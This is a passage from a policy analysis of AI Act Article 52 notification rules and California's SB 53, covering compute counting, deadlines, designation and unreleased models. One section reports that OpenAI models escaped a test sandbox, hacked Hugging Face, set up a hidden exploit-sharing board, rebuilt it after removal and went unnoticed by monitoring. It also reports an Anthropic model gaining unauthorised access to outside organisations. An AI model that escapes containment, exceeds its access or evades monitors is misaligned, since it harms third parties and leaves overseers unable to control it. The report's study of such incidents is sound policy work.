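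A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could exploit several of these choices. It could use whichever method gave the lower figure and assume a utilisation at the low end of the plausible range. It must count rejected samples from a successful batch of synthetic data, but it could describe a discarded batch as a failed experiment, which it may leave out. It could also publish its synthetic data, since the exclusion for public data applies regardless of who made the data. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar loophole by counting resources that the developer released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Distillation could lower the total the most, because it can remove an entire training run.

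Some of these choices would breach the guidelines. A developer must use its best judgement, so it cannot assume 30% utilisation if its logs record 50%. But publishing data or distilling a model is within the rules. Casper and colleagues want developers to file an itemised report that regulators can audit, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. The Commission asks for a description of the method only as part of a notification, so a developer whose total is below the threshold does not have to provide it.

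## The EU notification procedure, step by step

When a developer's compute estimate passes the threshold, the developer must send the estimate to the European Commission in writing. Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure briefly, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines provide most of the practical detail.

### The estimate before training

Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute, including compute for any later work it expects to count towards the threshold, before starting the large pre-training run.

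If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer files nothing but must closely monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and any further development of the model. Its plans can change substantially in that time. For example, it may plan a modest amount of post-training, then double it after seeing how well the model responds.

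In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it does not expect notification for a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated that model. Article 52 is worded more broadly and covers any model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of training compute. The guidelines tie notification to the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption currently applies only when training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or when a developer modifies a model that already has such capabilities using more than a third of its original training compute. A developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to notify the Commission under the Act's wording, but not under the Commission's current reading.

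### The two-week clock

The two-week deadline runs from when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Under the guidelines, a notification may be due before training ends if the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. A developer that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has two weeks from its own estimate to notify, and the deadline can fall before training begins.

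When a company plans in stages, it is harder to determine when it knew that a model would pass the threshold. A research team may propose a longer training run weeks before managers approve it, and the guidelines do not specify whose knowledge counts. A cautious developer would count from the proposal if it expected the managers to agree. The two weeks also start when the model passes the threshold, so a developer that loses track of its compute gets no extra time.

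A developer notifies once per model. The European Commission treats every version from one pre-training run as the same model, so a company can release a "new" model without notifying again. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

The same rule affects the grace period for older models. OpenAI released GPT-5 just too late to qualify on its own. But if GPT-5 came from the same pre-training run as an earlier OpenAI model already on sale in the EU, the Commission would treat the two as one model, and the grace period would cover GPT-5 until August 2027.

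### What the developer sends

Article 52 requires the notification to include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement. In its guidelines the Commission asks for two things in particular:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25);
- a description of how the developer made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

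Two significant figures are precise enough for an estimate that may be wrong by 30%. Rounding can produce an odd result near the threshold, where a developer that estimates 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission but reports the figure as 1.0 × 10^25.

A developer that accepts the classification can therefore file a very short notification. The Commission's list does not include test results, safety measures or a release date. The AI Office learns about those through the developer's other duties, or by asking.

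Developers must submit the notification through EU SEND, an online platform for confidential documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, an authorised representative can file on a developer's behalf, which matters for companies based outside the EU. Developers also use the platform to report serious incidents and to request reassessment of a designation. Signatories to the Code of Practice use it to send their safety frameworks and model reports, while non-signatories use it to explain how they intend to comply.

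### A timeline for an invented model

Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains a mid-sized language model during 2026.

| Date | What happens | Position under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Larkfield estimates 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2.0 × 10^24 for later work, a total of 8.0 × 10^24 | Below the threshold, so Larkfield files nothing but must monitor its compute |
| 2 February | Pre-training starts | No change |
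| 13 April | Pre-training ends after using 6.6 × 10^24, because Larkfield added more data | The expected total rises to 8.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold |
| 4 May | Managers approve a larger programme of reinforcement learning, which will take 4.5 × 10^24 instead of 2.0 × 10^24 | The expected total rises to 1.11 × 10^25, and the two weeks begin |
| 11 May | Reinforcement learning starts | No change |
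| 15 May | Larkfield files through EU SEND, reporting 1.1 × 10^25 and arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities | Three days before the deadline of 18 May |
| 19 July | The running total passes 10^25 | The systemic-risk duties begin |
| 7 September | Larkfield releases the model in the EU | The duties continue |
| 26 October | The Commission decides on Larkfield's arguments | Acceptance ends the duties that day, and rejection confirms that they have applied since 19 July |

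The Commission learns of the model nine weeks before it passes the threshold and almost four months before its release. If Larkfield had planned the larger programme from the start, its January estimate would have been 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notification would have been due on 26 January, a week before pre-training started. Planning in stages allowed Larkfield to notify sixteen weeks later without breaking any rule.

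Larkfield's filing could still be late. If the research team recommended the larger programme on 20 April and everyone expected the managers to agree, the Commission could argue that Larkfield could already foresee the result. That would move the deadline to 4 May and make the filing eleven days late. The Commission would need Larkfield's internal messages to make that argument.

### Arguing that a model should be left out

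Along with its notification, a developer may argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk even though it meets the threshold. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the arguments must be based on the model's specific characteristics. In its questions and answers about the guidelines, the European Commission says the developer can argue either that the model does not match the most advanced models or that it does not present systemic risks for some other reason.

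The argument about capabilities better suits a developer that has passed the compute threshold without building a leading model. The developer must supply the evidence. The Commission expects the information available at the time about the model's current or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model is unfinished, the developer can send forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis, in which it trains smaller versions of the model, plots their scores against compute, and extends the curve to the planned size.

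The guidelines also strongly advise developers to include other information relevant to capability: the model's architecture and number of parameters, the amount of training data and how the developer selected and processed it, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use, and the length of text it can handle at once. A developer that wants to leave the category is thus expected to reveal much more about its model at this stage than one that accepts the classification, which needs to provide only the number and method.

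The Commission then assesses whether the developer has presented "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" suggests that the evidence must plainly undermine the presumption, and that a close call goes against the developer. Article 52, however, requires the developer to "demonstrate" that the model does not present systemic risks, which would ordinarily take more than calling the presumption into question. The difference could matter for a model with mixed results, such as one that equals the leaders in mathematics but trails them in programming. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which standard applies.

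Under the guidelines, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Both points would help Larkfield. Its model is only about 10% over the threshold, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, is roughly five to eighteen times higher than Larkfield's figure. A developer that notified a model of the same size in 2023, the year the 10^25 figure dates from, would have had a much weaker case.

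Larkfield has to file in May, when it can test the pre-trained model but has barely begun reinforcement learning. Later training can raise scores sharply, as it seems to have done between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, so scores from May could badly understate what the model will do by September. Larkfield therefore has to forecast the effect of training it has not done, and it benefits from a low forecast. The Commission can partly allow for this by considering new information the developer submits after the notification, taking uncertainty into account in its decision, and setting conditions for looking at the model again.

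The developer's other possible argument is that its model has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk. This seems unlikely to succeed, because systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer that concedes the capabilities has conceded most of the case. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would be enough to show the absence of systemic risk.

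### Why safeguards do not count

The Commission does not accept safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests or monitoring how people use the model, as a reason for leaving a model out of the category, whether they already exist or are only planned. In its view, a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must continue to assess and reduce. The developer can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce those risks.

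Without this rule, good safeguards could take a model out of the category, and the developer would no longer have to test or maintain them.

Under this rule, a company that spends heavily on safeguards falls into the same category, with the same duties, as one that spends nothing, so the classification itself does not reward safety work. The Commission could reply that the careful company benefits later, because it will find the duties easier to meet.

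Careful selection of training data is harder to classify. A developer could remove most of the material on dangerous biology before training, so the model never learns much about it. This is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the guidelines list data selection among the facts that bear on capability. The European Commission's answers suggest testing whether the model would present systemic risks even without its safety measures. That test is easy to apply to a filter that a developer can switch off, but it is unclear what "without" would mean for a model that never saw the data.

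### While the Commission decides, and afterwards

The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and the developer has to comply with them while the Commission considers its arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a strong case could have to comply for months, as Larkfield does for 99 days in the example. If sending arguments paused the duties, every developer above the threshold would have a reason to send weak ones to gain time.

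Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision and let it respond. The developer can also see its file, subject to limits that protect other companies' secrets. The Commission must give reasons for accepting or rejecting the arguments. A rejection confirms the classification, and the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, not the date of the decision.

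If the Commission accepts the arguments, the developer is free of the extra duties once it learns of the decision. An open-source developer could also regain the exemptions that a model with systemic risk loses. But the developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, if it learns that they will, or if it becomes known that the decision relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance. It can also designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

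If the Commission accepts Larkfield's forecast, and Larkfield then doubles the reinforcement learning and gets much higher scores, Larkfield would have to notify again. If it connected the model to powerful tools that it had told the Commission it would not use, that would plausibly count as a substantial change too. As with the first notification, the Commission depends on the developer to recognise the change and report it.

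Article 52 also lets developers request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. They can apply no earlier than six months after the designation, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, they must wait at least six months from that decision before applying again.

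Developers whose models entered the category through the compute presumption have no equivalent right. This is awkward because a model that was among the best when its developer notified the Commission in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, yet Article 52 provides for counter-arguments only with the notification. When the Commission rejects a developer's arguments, it can set conditions for a later reassessment, but a developer that never contested the classification has no such decision to rely on.

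### When a developer stays silent

If the Commission designates a model that its developer should have reported, it can fine the developer for breaching the duty to notify. The systemic-risk duties also apply from the date the model met the condition, however much later the Commission designates it. If Larkfield had filed nothing and the Commission had found out in February 2027, Larkfield would have been subject to those duties since 19 July 2026. Unless it had fulfilled them anyway, it would have been in breach of them for more than half a year.

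If the Commission designates a model whose developer did not fail to notify, the duties start only when the developer learns of the designation. This is fair to a company that could not have known the Commission would choose its model.

A developer that fails to notify owes the duties from the same day whether it hid the model or miscounted its compute. Developers near the threshold therefore have good reason to keep careful records, because an honest mistake could leave them in breach for months before anyone discovers it.

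### What is known of notifications so far

The European Commission's account of the first year mentions that the AI Office received information from developers. As of December 2026, however, the Commission has not said how many notifications it has received, which developers sent them or which models they covered. No rebuttal has become public, nor has any decision to accept or reject one.

The indirect evidence is weak. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that an AI Office official said some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. The official's example was the public summary of training data, so the remark does not establish that anyone withheld a notification. The Commission considers notification one of the simpler duties and has told developers to file "without any further delay".

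The AI Office clearly had some idea by the summer of 2026 of which developers had models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked these developers additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The office could have identified them from their notifications, earlier meetings or public information.

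At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but declined to say which versions of their models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement steps made public mostly concern other duties. For example, the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn were about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

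The lack of any known rebuttal is a little surprising, because Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in 2026, and many of them must be well behind the leaders. Some developers may have filed rebuttals in confidence. Others may have decided that a rebuttal was not worth the disclosure, particularly if they had signed the Code of Practice and were already doing the work it requires. Some may be waiting for the threshold to rise. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in February that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for 2026 that might revise the threshold.

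Outsiders can check compliance much more easily when the law requires a public document. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, counts the training-data summaries the group could find and lists the models that seemed to lack one. Nobody outside the Commission can do the same for notifications. An outsider would need to see the filings and know which releases share a pre-training run before deciding that one was missing.

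## Capable models the EU duty can miss

The EU procedure works best when a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and intends to release it. It can miss models that match the most capable ones using less compute, and models that developers test or use in-house without putting them on the market. The Commission has several ways to deal with efficient models. For unreleased models, it must first establish that the AI Act applies, which became disputed after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

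### A strong model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it performs as well as the best models on the market. Article 52, as worded, ties the notification duty to high-impact capabilities, so the developer has two weeks to notify once it knows this.

Under the European Commission's narrower reading, the developer does not have to notify the Commission, because it has neither passed 10^25 FLOP nor modified someone else's model. According to two footnotes in the guidelines, this reading applies only until a delegated act changes the criteria.

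The wording of Article 52 favours the wider reading, since legislators could easily have written "exceeds the threshold" if they had meant that. The Commission can support the narrower reading with Recital 112, which links notification to the requirements that lead to the presumption. It can also argue that a duty with a two-week deadline, enforced by a fine, needs a clearer trigger. Article 51 calls for judging capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission has yet to specify, so a developer with mixed results could not tell whether its model counted.

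However, the narrow reading applies only to the notification duty. The systemic-risk duties still apply from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities, so a developer could owe all four without having to notify anyone.

| Question about the 6 × 10^24 model | If capabilities trigger notification (wording of Article 52) | If only compute or modification does (Commission guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
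| Must the developer notify? | Yes, within two weeks | No |
| Do the systemic-risk duties apply? | Yes, once the model has high-impact capabilities | Yes, from the same moment |
| How does the Commission learn of the model? | From the developer | From public information, its own questions or an expert alert |
| What can it do if it hears nothing? | Designate the model and fine the developer for not notifying | Designate the model under Annex XIII |

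The guidelines would also require a firm that modified this model with more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP to notify, because the model has high-impact capabilities. The original developer would not have to, even though it used three times that much compute.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act's definitions to mean that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk to fall within the category. The Commission accepts that a model with such capabilities may exceptionally present no systemic risk, but it expects the developer to prove this in a notification. A developer whose model is below the threshold sends no notification, so in practice it would decide for itself whether the model presents a systemic risk.

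DeepSeek's R1 came fairly close to being a capable model that the EU duty misses. DeepSeek reported that V3, R1's base model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula. If post-training made up a fifth of R1's total, that total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the duty to notify applied, it scored about as well on several mathematics and programming tests as OpenAI's o1, which was then among the strongest models on sale.

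Repeating this against later models would be harder. Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude Opus 4's training compute is 8 to 33 times that of the hypothetical model, so a developer would have to train far more efficiently to match Opus 4 from scratch. Distillation would be easier, because the compute used to train the teacher model does not count towards the student's total.

### Designation under Annex XIII

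The Commission can still bring an efficient model into the category by designating it. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must take into account when it decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, time or energy that training took;
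- the kinds of input and output, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
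- the number of registered end-users.

For the model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the criteria on size and compute would do little to support designation, so the European Commission would have to rely on test results. The Commission cites the criterion on evaluations when it says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The two criteria on reach don't depend on a model's capability, so the Commission could use them to designate a model of middling capability that many businesses had come to depend on. The Commission can also update the list of criteria by delegated act.

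*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the criteria to ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Training it took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that ESM3 could help someone with certain stages of making a biological weapon, and that the Commission could designate the model because this is a high-impact capability.

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the argument works only if the model counts as one. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a general-purpose model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines treat models built only to play chess or forecast the weather as too narrow, even at 10^24 FLOP. They allow exceptions for models that turn out to be general without fitting the rule of thumb, and the mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII suggests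 that legislators had models trained on such data in mind. Even so, a protein model is a hard first case for designation, and an efficient language model would be easier because it is clearly general-purpose.

The Commission also has to find a model before designating it. It can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation, but open-source developers below the systemic-risk tier don't have to keep any. The exemption is a limited problem because anyone can download an open model and test it. A closed model is harder to judge if its developer describes it only in a short announcement.

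### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can help find such models by sending the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. The Commission may then use its investigative powers after informing the member states' representatives on the AI Board, but does not have to. Article 52 mentions only alerts about concrete risks as a starting point for designation, but this makes little practical difference because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

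The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of two years. The European Commission lists compute measurement and capability evaluation among their fields, so the panel should be able to recognise a model that performs far better than its compute would suggest. But to get documents from a developer, the panel must ask the Commission to demand them and show why it needs them.

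The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duty to notify began to apply. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November members were still deciding the scope of their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert. Most of the panel's known work so far has been helping the AI Office draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

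### Changing the threshold or adding tests

A delegated act under Article 51 could move the compute threshold and also add benchmarks and indicators. These changes would affect efficient models very differently.

Much of the pressure on the Commission is to raise the threshold, because so many models now pass it. Raising it to 10^26 would spare many developers of ordinary models, but it would leave the invented model even further below the threshold, and the Commission would have to use Annex XIII to designate every strong model between the old threshold and the new one. Outsiders would also be less certain about which models pass. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, for example, is entirely above the current threshold but includes 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would catch the invented model, along with many weaker ones.

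Adding a capability test would address the gap. The Commission's footnotes are based on the absence of such a test, so a delegated act that added one would create a new trigger for notification. A developer with a strong model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then have to notify.

The Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, set up a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to categorise models. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* reports that the centre has published six reports relevant to how the Act treats general-purpose models. None of this advice has yet become a legal test. In the guidelines, the Commission says only that it will keep looking for criteria other than compute that smaller developers could apply fairly easily, and that it may use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

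A test-based trigger would bring back the weaknesses of benchmarks that made compute attractive as a measure. Tests need a finished model, so the AI Office would lose its early warning, and a developer that preferred not to know the results could delay testing. A low compute threshold could determine which developers must test, and the results could determine which of them must notify. This would catch efficient models without requiring every small developer to test, though it would still rely on developers to test properly.

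The European Commission's review of the threshold does not appear to have led to a proposed or adopted delegated act by early December.

### Models that have not been released

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release. Yet a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when its model is only a research project.

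The guidelines deal with this by treating a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run. A developer that expects to release a model notifies in advance, as a future provider. This fits Recital 112 but is harder to reconcile with the definitions, and a developer could argue that no duty exists until release. Larkfield, the invented company in the previous section, had to notify by 18 May and released its model on 7 September. If the duty began only at release, its notification would not have been due until 21 September, eighteen weeks after the May deadline and too late to give the early notice that legislators wanted.

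The guidelines do not settle whether the duty applies when a developer has no plan to release its model. A company might train with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and intend to use the result only for its own research, or it might be undecided or change its mind. Whether a duty exists would then depend on the company's intentions, which are even harder for a regulator to check than its compute. Long periods of private use are normal. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in-house before they went on sale.

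Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use. Recital 97 says that the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. That leaves room to argue that some internal use is covered. If a model writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot, for example, the Commission could call it essential to the product. A company might answer with Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption could cover a model that only designs experiments, but is unlikely to cover one that also does the company's accounts. California's law avoids the problem by expressly covering risks from internal use.

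The Commission's tools for efficient models are of limited help here because designation, alerts and documentation requests all concern general-purpose models, and a model still in development may not legally count as one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. DW reports that, according to OpenAI, the company was measuring the models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models used a substantial amount of compute to find a way onto the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to meet the goals of the test. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying that the models included "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model".

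Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes further details that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Several copies of the models had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a shared message board, where they posted working exploits for one another. OpenAI found the board, wiped it and closed the vulnerabilities, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring system for such behaviour missed all this. Staff noticed roughly two months later, and only because unusually heavy traffic from the models had caused an outage. A duty to report would not have brought the news any sooner, because OpenAI apparently did not know about the activity during those two months.

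In a similar incident the same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, assessed the Hugging Face case. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that basic cybersecurity had been lacking, but also that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. On the panel's account, a model can therefore be dangerous well before anyone decides to sell it.

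### Whether the Act applied

The dispute that followed was mainly about reporting the incident, but it also matters for notification. If the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model under test, the developer has no duty to report incidents involving it or to notify.

Küsters thinks the incident probably fell outside the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to providers whose models are on the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. He regards the gap as structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts AI with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as on scheduled ones. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch, who sits on the EU's scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI did have to report this incident, though developers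 may not have to report future ones.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a break-in at another company may not count as such testing, even though it happened in the real world. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That describes a deliberate trial, and OpenAI meant to keep its models contained. In MLex (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

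The Commission may have a better argument under its rule that versions from one pre-training run are the same model. If the pre-release model shared a pre-training run with a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that the pre-release model was already on the market and that the exemption for pre-market testing no longer applied. OpenAI's wording also seems to imply that GPT-5.6 Sol was not a pre-release model, although MLex describes the escaped models as unreleased. Both points depend on facts that OpenAI has not made public. Neither would help with a company's first model from a new pre-training run.

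The Commission has so far relied on a third argument, that a developer's internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's, might amount to placing it on the market. It told MLex that it would assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered such escapes. He also argued that the risk arises when the technology exists, not when a company releases it to the public.

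Despite this uncertainty, the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, and both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The companies had to account for every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission described these questions in November but did not say whether it considers the Act to cover models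 under test.

The Commission could not settle the matter with a delegated act, which can change the thresholds and criteria for systemic risk but not the Act's scope or definitions. Only the Court of Justice or an amendment could provide a binding answer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has shown no sign of wanting an amendment. On 9 October, the day she met the scientific panel about loss of control, she said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

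## California and New York: developers decide whether they are covered

California has largely avoided the European dispute over unreleased models because SB 53 applies to a developer once it begins training. But a developer that concludes the law doesn't cover it does not notify the state.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which an expert working group recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can then check their claims. SB 53 gives the state much less help in checking whether a company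 is covered.

### The two coverage tests

The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI laws, defines its terms in steps:

- A foundation model is an AI model with broad training data, a general-purpose design and the ability to adapt to many distinct tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
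- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

California's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's. Larkfield, the hypothetical company that had to notify the Commission of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would need about nine times as much compute to reach California's threshold. That would take 25,000 chips about 93 days, assuming each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 50% utilisation.

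The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model. SB 53 has no other counting rules. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, failed experiments or merged models, all of which the Commission's annex addresses, and it sets no margin of error. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, the total under the Commission's method is 1.05 × 10^26. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of a training run, and that its model is therefore below the threshold.

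The statute is also unclear about companies that adapt someone else's model. The sentence on which compute to count refers to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying who built it, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a rival's open model could qualify as a frontier model. The company that fine-tuned it is probably not a frontier developer, though, because that definition depends on how much compute the company itself has used or intends to use.

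A company becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations, because the definition includes the words "intends to use." The EU rule also depends on a developer's plans, but it requires the developer to report them.

The revenue test is simpler, since companies already keep accounts. It includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or share a controlling owner, so a large group cannot escape the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train one of the world's most capable models and stay in the lower tier. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged in the law's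 findings that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The developer applies both tests itself. SB 53 doesn't require it to record its calculation or explain the result to anyone. Outsiders can often establish a company's revenue, but its compute use is harder to establish. For example, Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude Opus 4 includes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate doesn't show whether that model is a frontier model under the law.

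The legislature seems to have expected this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The legislature would have to adopt any changes.

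Employees are the other possible check, because they could reveal that a developer has wrongly treated itself as exempt. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law. However, the term includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster and sees the compute logs might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

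### What a covered developer publishes and reports

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from its own internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious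 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

SB 53 prescribes the topics a developer must address, but the developer sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. The statute then requires the developer to follow what it wrote.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The system cards that developers already publish with new models can serve as these reports.

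A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a frontier model available to others. If a company kept a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in-house and sold a smaller model distilled from it with 3 × 10^25 operations, it would probably not owe a report for the model its customers use. Its framework would still have to cover the larger model.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer sends these summaries only to the state, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies.

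Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
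- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require that someone be hurt or that the damage be enormous. The fourth requires no harm, but it leaves the developer to judge what counts as deception and whether the risk has materially increased.

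### New York adds a filing

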